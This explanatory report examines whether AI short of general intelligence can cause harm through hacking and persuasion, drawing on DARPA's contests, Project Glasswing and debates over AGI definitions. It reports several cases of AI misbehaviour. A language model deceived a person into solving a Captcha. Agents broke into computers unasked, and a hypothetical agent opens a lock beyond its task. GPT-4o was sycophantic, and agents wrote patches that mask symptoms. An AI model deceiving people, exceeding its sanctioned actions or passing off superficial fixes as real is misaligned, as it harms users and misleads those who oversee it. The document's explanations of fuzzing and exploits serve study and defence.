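# Hacking and Manipulation by AI That Falls Short of General Intelligence

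## Narrow AI, general AI and the terms of attack and influence

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can find and exploit flaws in software, and some can change what people believe or do by talking with them. Some researchers and commentators argue that these abilities already make such systems a safety problem, whether or not anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system at least as capable as people at most or all intellectual work. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that in the near term he worried less about superintelligent machines than about mediocre ones with many users and wide access to the world. A later article, Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, forecasts more specifically that if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide harms should come from systems that are superhuman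 in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

Whether these claims are right depends partly on evidence and partly on what "narrow" and "general" mean, and both terms are hard to define.

### Narrow, general-purpose and general

A narrow AI system is competent at only one task or a small group of tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. A narrow system can still be highly capable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cite the Go-playing program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", on a scale where "virtuoso" means the 99th percentile of skilled adults. A narrow system can be recognized by how poorly it adapts to change. According to Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, a small change in the context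 or specification usually forces people to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it performs as well again.

A general-purpose model has learned from broad data and can perform many tasks, though it may do worse than a person at most of them. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. "General-purpose" describes the model's range of uses, not its level of ability, so a general-purpose model can be far from AGI.

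How far a system falls short of AGI depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as equalling or surpassing human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects other definitions, including one by Suleyman and Bhaskar that requires AGI to surpass the smartest humans in every cognitive skill. A system could match a well-educated adult and still fall far short of Suleyman and Bhaskar's definition.

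*Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to an influential scheme that sorted systems only into "narrow" and "general". They proposed five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. On their view, narrow AI and AGI are the ends of a scale, and most of the systems relevant to this report fall between them.

Placing present systems on a scale still leaves out the most important fact about them, which is that their capabilities are uneven, usually described as "jagged". They exceed experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, and cites a 2023 field experiment in which management consultants did better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked much the same. Users could not easily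 tell beforehand which kind of task they faced.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the unevenness. They took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, weighted each at 10%, and adapted the kinds of tests psychologists give people for use on AI systems. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 points out of 10 for visual processing, and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Both models are now old and the totals are a poor guide to current ones, so the pattern of strengths and weaknesses is the more useful result.

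Later models' abilities were still uneven. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built 85 picture puzzles that nobody can solve at a glance, such as following a rope through its tangles or counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which led most leaderboards for reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Agents built on such models did better when they could write and run their own image-analysis code, solving between 24.7% and 50.6%, but they often failed to notice when the code had gone wrong. The test predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so this weakness may have lessened since.

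Results like these are reassuring only if the harmful task requires the abilities the system lacks. Hacking mostly takes place in text (source code, commands, error messages), so trouble with tangled ropes hardly hinders an attacker. Such weaknesses hinder persuasion even less. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities of the systems it covered, while action planning and object permanence (the understanding that a hidden object still exists) were among the weakest. Weak planning should hamper a long break-in much more than a ten-minute conversation.

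### Three meanings of "narrow"

People who call a dangerous system narrow may mean any of three things, and the difference decides what their evidence can prove.

A system is *narrow by construction* if its makers built it for one task and it can do nothing else. It is *narrow by profile* if it learned from broad data and can attempt almost anything, but excels in only a few domains. A general-purpose model is *narrow by use* if its user gives it only one job.

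In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, programs competed to attack and repair software without human help. They were clearly narrow AI, built for this work and unable to do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

Cicero, which Meta built to negotiate with people in the board game Diplomacy, also counts as narrow AI, because the definition concerns competence and Cicero's was specialised. Its origin was broader, though. Its makers started its dialogue component from a language model trained on broad text, then trained that component on records of the game. Cicero therefore shows how a specialised system can be developed from a more general one.

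A chatbot that a swindler uses to write to lonely strangers can be called narrow only because of how it is used. The model keeps all its other abilities and will still give the swindler a soup recipe if he asks for one.

The remaining case is the frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, which also leads in hacking. "Narrow" is a poor description of it. The label is defensible if the model is mediocre at much else, but the same model may also draft contracts, translate and do mathematics at a high level, and the label becomes harder to defend as developers fix the model's remaining weaknesses. It is more accurate to call such a model general-purpose and then ask whether it is AGI.

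Informed people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man tied his statement to a definition or a test. It also reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the test and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, does not expect AGI until 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists continuous learning and memory among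 the gaps he sees. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains why such disputes persist. If AGI means parity with an educated adult across the full range of cognitive abilities, a system with one serious weakness does not qualify, and the systems of 2025 did not. Other definitions have different criteria and can lead to a different conclusion about the same system.

These distinctions determine what each kind of evidence can support. The contest machines and Cicero can support the claim in its strictest form, that a system with a single skill can attack or deceive. Persuasion experiments with chatbots, and cases of fraud, influence campaigns and companion apps, mostly involve general-purpose models assigned to one job, so they support the claim for systems that are narrow by use. Tests in which frontier models attack simulated networks, and cases in which AI agents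 broke into computers without being asked, concern systems that are narrow by profile at best. This evidence can show that AI is dangerous before it reaches AGI, which is different from showing that narrow systems are dangerous. Even that more modest conclusion assumes that the model in question was not AGI. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption for a model from 2023 or 2024, but some of the best-known people in the industry dispute it for Astra.

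### The vocabulary of attack

The security terms are easier, and can all be explained with one example, a holiday cottage with a keypad lock that its owner can control over the internet.

For a few seconds after a restart, the lock's software accepts any code. This is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary also counts weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities. By that definition, an owner who never changes the code between guests has a vulnerability even if the software has no flaws.

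An *exploit* is code, or a sequence of actions, that takes advantage of the flaw. Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a set of lecture notes, calls it a tool that misuses a vulnerability. For the cottage, it might be a short program that remotely restarts the lock and then immediately sends "0000". Someone may find the flaw without being able to write the exploit, for example by noticing that the lock misbehaves after a power cut but not knowing how to trigger a restart from the road.

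Burglars who run their program before the manufacturer has a repair to offer are using a *zero-day*. Bengio and colleagues define the term as a flaw unknown to the provider, who has therefore had zero days to repair it, and NIST's definition of a *zero day attack* also requires a previously unknown vulnerability. The security practitioner Lenny Zeltser describes two usages, one based on whether a repair exists and the other on whether the flaw is widely known. These can differ when the manufacturer has learned of the flaw and is still working on a repair. The absence of a repair is the better test, because the owner has nothing to install whether or not the manufacturer knows of the flaw.

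A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Once the flaw is disclosed, it is called an *n-day*, a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a patch, though many owners have not installed it. If the cottage's owner ignores update notices, the cottage stays open to anyone who reads the manufacturer's announcement.

Many users are slow to install patches, and attackers know it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *be jolly but watch out for zero and n day follies* describes how the criminal group Cl0p exploited a flaw in a product called GoAnywhere to attack its users in February 2023. Analysts counted another 60 victims of the same flaw in March, although a patch had been out for weeks. Attackers had also been exploiting a flaw in Citrix networking equipment since August 2023, and reported attacks rose after Citrix published the vulnerability and the patch in October.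 Disclosure starts a race between users installing the patch and attackers exploiting the flaw. An AI system would help attackers even if it found no new flaws and only shortened the time from disclosure to working exploit.

An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Given the goal of opening the cottage door, it sends a request to the lock, reads the reply, picks its next step and continues until the door opens or it has nothing left to try. A chatbot asked about the lock only produces text, and a person must carry out any steps it describes.

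A burglar can also get the door code by phoning the owner, claiming to be tonight's guest and saying he has lost the message that contained it. This is *social engineering*, gaining access or money by deceiving a person instead of defeating a machine. Phishing, its most familiar form, uses deceptive emails, messages or websites to obtain passwords and similar information. In 2023 Marcus drew attention to an early case of a machine deceiving a person. OpenAI had reported that a language model tricked someone into solving a Captcha, a test that websites use to keep programs out.

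Social engineering is both hacking and influence, but influence also takes other forms. *Persuasion* is any attempt, honest or not, to change beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. *Manipulation* influences people by tricking them, pressuring them or bypassing their judgement, though accounts of it differ.

### Misuse, accident and unsanctioned action

Suppose that an AI agent has let a stranger into the cottage. Responsibility, and the remedy, depend on how it came about.

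If a burglar told the agent to open the door, the harm is *misuse*, because a person used the system to cause it and the system did as it was told. If the owner had put the agent in charge of bookings and it sent the code to the wrong guest, the harm is an *accident*, because sending codes was its job and it made a mistake. In a third case, the owner asked the agent only to find out whether the heating was on. The agent could not reach the thermostat, discovered the flaw in the lock, and opened the door so that a passing neighbour could look. That is an *unsanctioned action*, a harmful or forbidden step that nobody asked for, though the agent may have carried it out without error.

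Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are harms that spread through society as people come to rely on AI. They count any failure to operate as the developer or user intended as a malfunction, so the term would cover both the misdirected code and the opened door. It is useful to distinguish the two when discussing hacking, because greater competence should make misdirected codes rarer, but an agent has to be fairly competent to find the flaw in the lock.

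Evidence about one category is of only limited use in understanding the other. A thousand documented frauds show what people will do with a chatbot, but almost nothing about what an agent does when its instructions don't cover a situation. Some cases also fall on the border between the categories. If an owner types "get that door open, whatever it takes" and the agent breaks in, it is arguable whether the owner asked for the break-in, and nobody can classify the case without reading the instruction.

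## The argument that danger does not require general intelligence

Several writers have argued, in different words, that a system far short of AGI can be dangerous. Their shared reasoning is short:

1. How much harm a system can do depends on its ability in a damaging domain, its access to targets and the scale at which it works.
2. None of these requires competence in most other domains.
3. Hacking and persuasion are damaging domains.
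4. So a system can be dangerous without being general.

The conclusion is only that an AI system without general intelligence could be dangerous. One example would be enough to prove this, but the conclusion does not establish how common such systems are or how much attention they deserve.

The argument's main difficulty is premise 2. A system clearly doesn't need broad competence to have access and scale, since a company can connect a poor program to a million inboxes as easily as a good one. It is much less clear that a system can be good at hacking or persuasion without being good at many other things.

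### Access and scale

Marcus argues that danger depends mostly on access. He thinks people throughout history have been dangerous more because of their power than their intelligence. A fool with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. In 2023 he applied this to language models, which posed little problem while only specialists knew of them but could do more damage once criminals took an interest and companies began connecting them to other software. One such company, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let models operate almost any program. The models had improved over the same period, so the added danger can't be attributed to access alone, but wider access would have raised the danger even if the models had stayed the same.

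Scale matters because it can make up for a low success rate.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a program sends a fraudulent message to 20,000 people and deceives 0.5% of them, or 100 people. The only skill it needs is writing the message. A human swindler who deceives 5% of the people he writes to, ten times the program's rate, must write 2,000 letters to deceive as many. At 20 letters a day, this takes him 100 days.

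The calculation leaves out spam filters, which would catch many of the messages, and it assumes a constant success rate, which would fall as recipients learned of the scheme. People also have to find the 20,000 addresses and collect the money, and the program can be narrow only because they do that work.

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security writer Schneier (2021) expects AI to make it possible to tailor messages to individuals on a large scale. A con artist shapes his story to one person, while an advertiser sends the same message to everyone. AI could send everyone a different message. In one of his examples, the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality. Perhaps half were submitted under stolen identities, and 1.3 million were copies of one template with a few words changed, which made them easy to spot. In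 the other, researchers later used a text generator to submit 1,000 comments on a question about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each comment sounded different, and the site's administrators took them all for the views of real people until the researchers told them otherwise. Administrators with no reason for suspicion are easy to fool, but the program needed only the ability to write plausible paragraphs about a single policy to fool them.

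Schneier worries about the speed and volume of machine persuasion. He doesn't claim that it does more damage to the person persuaded than human persuasion would.

### Persuasion as a narrow skill

People who expect narrow persuaders to work well give three reasons, all to do with training. Feedback is plentiful, because huge numbers of people can react in detail to what a system tells them. Whether one person changes her mind depends little on events elsewhere, so the system can ignore most of the world. And human psychology changes slowly, so lessons from last year's conversations still apply.

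Hacking gives clear feedback, since an exploit either works or fails, and a single piece of software is a well-defined target. But software changes constantly, and knowledge of a particular flaw becomes less useful as users install the patch.

The three reasons are plausible, but each is weaker than it looks. The feedback that is easy to collect is a click or an answer at the end of a chat, while a propagandist may want a vote six months later. A person who changes her mind may be talked out of it by her husband when she gets home. And although psychology is stable, people do learn to recognise particular tricks. The claim itself requires only a machine that is good at playing on the emotions of people who are off their guard, not one that can out-argue people in general.

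Kokotajlo (2020) wrote *Persuasion Tools* shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model. One of the tools he imagined was a "coach" that reads a conversation and advises a human persuader on what to say next. A system that couldn't hold a good conversation itself might still make a useful coach, and he thought one that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

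However, Kokotajlo expected slow progress and improving defences, and he thought society's ability to reason collectively would decline somewhat but not massively. The post's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", suggests a much more severe outcome, and he later called the wording a mistake.

### How much harm a narrow system could do

The writers who make this argument differ most in how much harm they envision. Kokotajlo worries that the public will reason somewhat worse. Marcus's concerns range from fraud and propaganda to terrorism that leads to nuclear war, though he says nobody has any idea how likely this is. Transformer warns of damaging cyberattacks at scale and of experts using a biological model to develop a weapon. It concedes that loss of control depends on AGI. That is reasonable if it means permanent loss of control, but an unsanctioned break-in is a small loss of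 control and requires much less than AGI.

Turchin and Denkenberger make the most extreme version of this argument in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, where they define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation. They sort possible catastrophes by whose action causes them and by the AI's level of power, which is "narrow", "young" (somewhat above human level and improving itself) or "mature" (already in control of the world). At the narrow level, they describe a computer virus that is superhuman at finding vulnerabilities or writing phishing emails. It might, for example, read a victim's correspondence and send a colleague an infected file disguised as the new version of an article.

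Turchin and Denkenberger admit that a virus that affected only one kind of target, such as military robots or power stations, would not cause extinction. Extinction would take many viruses at once, or a single virus able to affect almost every computerised system.

A virus of the second kind would need a broad range of abilities. It would have to use human language, adapt to many types of hardware and perhaps model the world around it. It counts as narrow in their scheme only because the next level up begins above most humans, so "narrow" covers nearly everything below. Their example suggests that a system needs more breadth to do greater harm, unless other systems or people supply what it lacks. A program that can only write messages can swindle a hundred people, but ending civilisation would take something much closer to general competence, or a great many narrow systems failing or attacking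 together.

### Whether skill and breadth can come apart

The most serious objection to premise 2 is that real attacks draw on many kinds of knowledge. In 2017, the Chinese military broke into the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used software package. As Schneier recounts, the intruders then moved from a complaints website to other parts of the network, found usernames and passwords, used them to go further, and over four months downloaded personal information on 147 million people. A narrow tool could have found the flaw in Struts, but the rest of the operation required navigating an unfamiliar company's network and knowing what was worth taking.

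Schneier thinks a hacker is only as good as his understanding of the target and how it interacts with the rest of the world. He uses "hacking" broadly, to include exploiting loopholes in any system of rules, and he expects AI to find new loopholes first in finance, where the rules are close to being formulas. He thinks a hack like curving the blade of a hockey stick, which made shots faster and broke no rule, would be much harder for AI to find. An AI would have to understand players' bodies and the aerodynamics of the puck as well as the rulebook.

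Persuasion can need breadth too. Schneier imagines "persona bots", fake people who spend most of their time in online groups about knitting or model railways and occasionally post something political. A bot that knew nothing about knitting would soon give itself away. Long schemes are harder still for a narrow system because feedback is harder to get. An extortionist may not find out for months whether his method leads to arrest, and no one can easily give a machine thousands of practice runs of such a scheme.

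So danger and generality tend to rise together, but the argument needs only one exception. One candidate is Mayhem, a program that was narrow by design and won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. It was not very frightening, since it finished last against human teams that same year, and tests of small or specialised models are the obvious place to look for better examples. The tendency still limits the argument's usefulness. If the easiest way to get an excellent hacker is to build a model that is good at most things, the most capable machine hackers will usually be general-purpose models, and truly narrow ones will matter much less.

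Some people reject the distinction between narrow and general AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* includes the complaint that it is "a spook", useful as terminology but confusing to anyone who takes it for something real. The argument does not depend on this distinction. If generality is a matter of degree, the conclusion becomes that some systems are dangerous well before they reach the top of the scale, which is arguably what the argument's defenders meant.

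Schneier's and Transformer's own examples support the weaker wording. Schneier set out to write about specialised AI because he thought practical uses of general AI were probably decades away, but his persona bots run on systems like GPT-3, which can write about nearly anything. Transformer's example of emotional manipulation is the extreme sycophancy of GPT-4o, another general-purpose model. At most, these systems are narrow in how they are used. They are still fair examples of danger short of AGI, since hardly anyone called either of them AGI.

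People no longer agree that the newest models fall short of general intelligence. Someone who thinks, as Jensen Huang does, that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra can reject anything Astra does as evidence of what lesser systems can do. A defender of the argument would then have to rely on older, weaker models. The harms on record would be smaller, but the conclusion would stand, because whatever those models have done is possible without AGI.

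### Whether ordinary institutions would contain narrow tools

Optimists accept that narrow tools can do harm but expect society to cope. They argue that politicians would have strong reason to quickly ban a machine that could take over a person's judgement, because they would be among its most valuable targets. Protective software could become as common as spam filters, and widespread distrust of AI should make people careful about letting one system run the electricity grid. These optimists acknowledge that tools for detecting fakes tend to lag behind the tools for making them, and that defenders may not do as well as they have against spam.

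Critics reply by pointing to the stock market. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes. Regulators introduced new rules, but in August 2015 the prices of many exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like shares) still diverged from the value of their holdings. Automated trading in this period mostly followed strategies that people had written, so it was cruder than most of what people now call AI. Critics also ask what would defend people against persuasion. One gloomy answer is that, in the long run, people will need either AI that can tell a correct argument from one that merely persuades, or a closed group of people and machines they already trust.

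Schneier expects AI to favor software's defenders in the long run, because a company can run a flaw-finding AI on its own code and fix what it finds before release. He worries about the transition, when attackers can use the same AI to attack old code that nobody can patch. He is less hopeful about society, because laws are much harder to patch than software. A drafting error in the 2017 US tax law left bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more, and Congress took about two years to repeal the provision, although everyone agreed it was a mistake. If lawmakers need that long to fix an undisputed error, they would struggle with thousands of loopholes that an AI had found and somebody was profiting from.

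Turchin and Denkenberger think that antivirus companies could prepare if AI-driven viruses appeared gradually, and that people could switch off the most vulnerable systems, but that a sudden breakthrough or a coordinated surprise attack might overwhelm these defenses. The optimists may well be right about most narrow tools. Even so, containment only limits how many people a tool harms and for how long, and it usually starts after someone has been hurt, just as spam filters became common because there was already a lot of spam.

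### What generality adds

The argument supports the claim that AI can cause harm without being AGI. That claim is easy to confuse with the claim that generality adds nothing to harm, which the argument does not support and which is almost certainly false.

Suppose two systems are equally good at finding software flaws and have the same access and number of targets. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also read the documents on the computers it enters, work out which are valuable, write to the accounts department in the chief executive's style, and change its plan when someone notices. The second system is clearly more dangerous, but the two would be equally dangerous if Premise 1 listed everything that harm depends on. Premise 1 is therefore defensible only as a list of things that can be enough for serious harm.

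None of the writers who argue that danger doesn't require AGI denies that generality adds to the danger. Marcus calls present language models a dress rehearsal for technology that may be harder to control. Transformer says AGI has terrifying risks of its own. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment an AI gains power over the whole world.

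A more general system also needs less human help. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that narrow AIs depend mainly on people, and for that reason doubt that methods for controlling a superintelligence would work on narrow AIs. But the police can look for the people involved. In the example of the 20,000 messages, someone had to buy the addresses and open the bank account. If the system could do those jobs itself, the police would have fewer people to find.

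## How machines find, exploit and repair software flaws

Mayhem, the program that won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, could work on software and do nothing else. It relied mainly on fuzzing and symbolic execution, two methods that predate language models and remain in use alongside them. A toy program of four lines is enough to explain both:

```
read code      (a whole number below one billion)
read name
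if 3 × code + 7 equals 6178:
    copy name into a space with room for 8 letters
```

The flaw is in the last line. Nothing checks the length of the name, so a ninth letter overwrites whatever the computer keeps in the next piece of memory, and the program may crash.

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of inputs, many of them random or malformed, until one makes it fail. The toy program copies the name only when the code is 2057. If it always copied the name, a fuzzer would find the flaw almost immediately, because any long name would trigger it. As it is, trying every possible code at a thousand tries a second would take eleven and a half days. Good fuzzers improve on blind guessing by keeping any input that reaches a new part of the program and making small changes to it. That hardly helps here, because 2056 fails the test in exactly the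 same way as 9, so the result doesn't show that 2056 is closer.

*Symbolic execution* treats a program's input as an unknown, as in school algebra. It follows the program line by line, records the condition that leads to each branch, and passes the conditions to a solver. If a branch requires 3 × input + 7 = 6178, the solver finds that the input must be 2057, without guessing. Its weakness is that the number of routes through a program can double with every "if", so thirty independent "if" statements allow more than a billion routes.

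Symbolic execution and fuzzing work best together. Symbolic execution gets past the third line, and a fuzzer then tries names until a long one causes a crash. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, describes the same combination in Mayhem, which his company built. Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%, but the fuzzer often succeeded only because symbolic execution had first reached a promising part of the code.

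An attacker can turn a crash into an exploit only if the extra letters overwrite something important, such as the memory that determines which instruction runs next, with values that make the computer do what the attacker wants. Most bugs don't allow this. Brumley's group ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a free operating system, and found 13,875 new bugs. Only 250 of the resulting exploits, equal to under 2% of the bugs, would have let an attacker type commands on the machine. At about $21 per exploit, that is still a worrying result for a program running unattended.

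### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven of the more than 100 teams that entered reached the final. Each had spent two years preparing an autonomous system and could not intervene once the final began. According to Communications of the ACM, the seven computers stood on a stage with no outside network connection, and the only data link was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs.

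The systems received software that nobody had analysed before. It ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) explains that DECREE offered programs only seven basic services, such as reading and writing data, which made analysis simpler. The programs ranged from text-based games to web servers. Each system had to find flaws in them, attack its rivals' copies and patch its own. The organisers then gave every patch to the other systems, which could copy it or look for a way around it.

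This went on for 96 rounds and a little over nine hours. DARPA didn't publicise the scoring formula clearly, so the analyst who writes as fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, pieced it together, and one of the finalist teams later confirmed the result. For each program in each round, a system's score was:

availability × security × evaluation × 100

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch slowed the program or broke one of its features. The security score ranged from 1 to 2, with 2 for a program that no rival could exploit. The evaluation score ranged from 1 to 2 and rose with the number of rivals the system successfully attacked. A perfect performance earned 400 points. A system that left the program alone earned 200 if no rival had an exploit for it and 100 if one did.

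Because the formula multiplies its terms, a patch that reduced a program's availability by a tenth reduced the whole score by a tenth. Brumley's team concluded that running the flawed version could be better than applying a patch that slowed the program by more than 5%.

Mayhem won the $2 million prize with 270,042 points, even though it received data too slowly to do anything in roughly the last 30 rounds. Xandra scored 262,036 and Mechanical Phish 254,452. By fuzyll's estimate, a system that did nothing all day would have scored 258,500, enough for third place and $750,000. This makes the ranking poor evidence of skill, although the estimate relies on the organisers' scoring of each round and may miss late attacks that would have worked only on unpatched programs.

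Individual successes are better evidence. One of the systems found and proved a version of the "crackaddr" bug in the email program Sendmail. Researchers had written papers about this bug because automatic tools kept missing it.

The organisers of DEF CON's annual hacking contest then invited Mayhem to play against 14 human teams. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, said beforehand that any finish except last would be shocking (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem finished last, but close behind the next team. It scored 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, according to LegitBS (2016), the group running the contest. Brumley says that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

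The contest used the format Mayhem was built for, however. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* explains that all the challenges that year would be DECREE programs instead of the usual wide range. The result therefore can't show how Mayhem would have done inside a company's network, which it had no means of exploring.

Brumley was also the faculty mentor of the winning human team, so he could compare the team with Mayhem directly. At one point his students suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second, because it could keep track of a program state too complicated for a person to follow. But the danger from Mayhem was limited because it looked only for the kinds of flaw its makers had programmed it to look for, while people could invent new kinds of attack.

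### What language models add

Fuzzing and symbolic execution need some sign that a program has gone wrong, usually a crash, and many flaws give none. Suppose a website for holiday cottages displays a booking when a guest enters its number, but never checks whose booking it is. A guest who changes one digit can read a stranger's name and door code. Every page loads normally, so a fuzzer detects no error. Recognising the flaw requires knowing that the page is meant to show guests only their own bookings.

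Language models are trained on large amounts of code and writing about code. They can infer a program's purpose from its names, comments and documentation, and notice when a necessary check is missing. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the model also built an exploit that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Software can accept a forged certificate without crashing or otherwise behaving oddly. The News' *Project Glasswing explained* adds that the model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that millions of automated tests had missed.

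A model running as an agent can also check its guesses. With the toy program, it might try to overrun the space with a long name and find that nothing happens. It then rereads the code, sees that the third line stopped it, works out the number 2057, and tries again. Testing and revising guesses makes up for much of a model's unreliability, because running the program easily exposes the wrong ones.

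The same loop can repair a flaw. The agent writes a patch, rebuilds the program, and runs both the exploit and the program's ordinary tests. If the exploit still works or a test fails, the agent revises the patch.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, tested how well language models could do this on real software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, notes that the 2016 contest used simplified programs, while the new one used open-source software that hospitals and energy systems depend on. Seven of 42 teams reached the final. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 software projects and invented most of the flaws for the contest, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Each system worked without human help for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model use.

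A patch earned up to 6 points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned at most 2, because a patch saves a maintainer more work. Late submissions lost up to half their points, and a system that submitted too many wrong answers lost part of its score. Unlike in 2016, attacking a rival earned no points.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and a completed task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of slides from the runner-up, shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs and that the six real flaws in C went unpatched.

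Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Several of these researchers had competed in the contest or helped run it, and they had access to its full records. They found that the final ranking mostly reflected which systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. But Trail of Bits' system and the third-placed one both stalled partway through, probably because one large project needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

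Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same flaws in laboratory conditions to see what language models had contributed. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where programs tend to reject input that breaks the rules of a complicated file format. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Their models could work out a format from the source code and write a short script to produce valid files. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system started with information about which recent change to the software to examine, which made the search much easier. The models did badly when an input had to pass through several steps of encryption.

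Nobody tested each system without its language models, so the models' contribution is inferred. The inference is reasonable because three of the systems consisted of little more than basic fuzzing and language models, and they still found flaws that fuzzing alone had missed.

These systems are harder to classify than Mayhem because each was specialised software for finding and repairing flaws but depended on general-purpose models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. The leader of the third-placed team, Theori, told reporters that his system would still function without its non-AI part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. No one could claim that it would function without the model. In nine years, the leading entries had gone from software that could do only a narrow job to general-purpose models given one.

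### How good the repairs are

A patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents the planted flaws along with inputs that triggered them. Experts then read the patches that passed and judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Even the more accurate contest systems got 16% to 21% wrong.

Some of these patches only hid the symptom. For instance, when a program could loop forever, an agent would cap the number of repetitions instead of correcting the error that kept the loop going. Others changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. A wrong patch can be worse than none if the maintainer trusts it and stops working on the flaw. The agents in this test used models from 2025. Zhang and colleagues note striking progress in bug finding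 and repair since then, so the error rates may well have fallen.

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public and let about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use it to search their own software for flaws through a programme called Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reported in June that the company was adding about 150 more. Anthropic expected the head start to be short because many other AI companies would probably have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

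The participants found flaws easily. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects in the first weeks and identified 6,202 serious vulnerabilities. The company and six outside firms checked 1,752 of them, and more than 90% were real. Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found in Firefox 148, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

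Repairs came much more slowly. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

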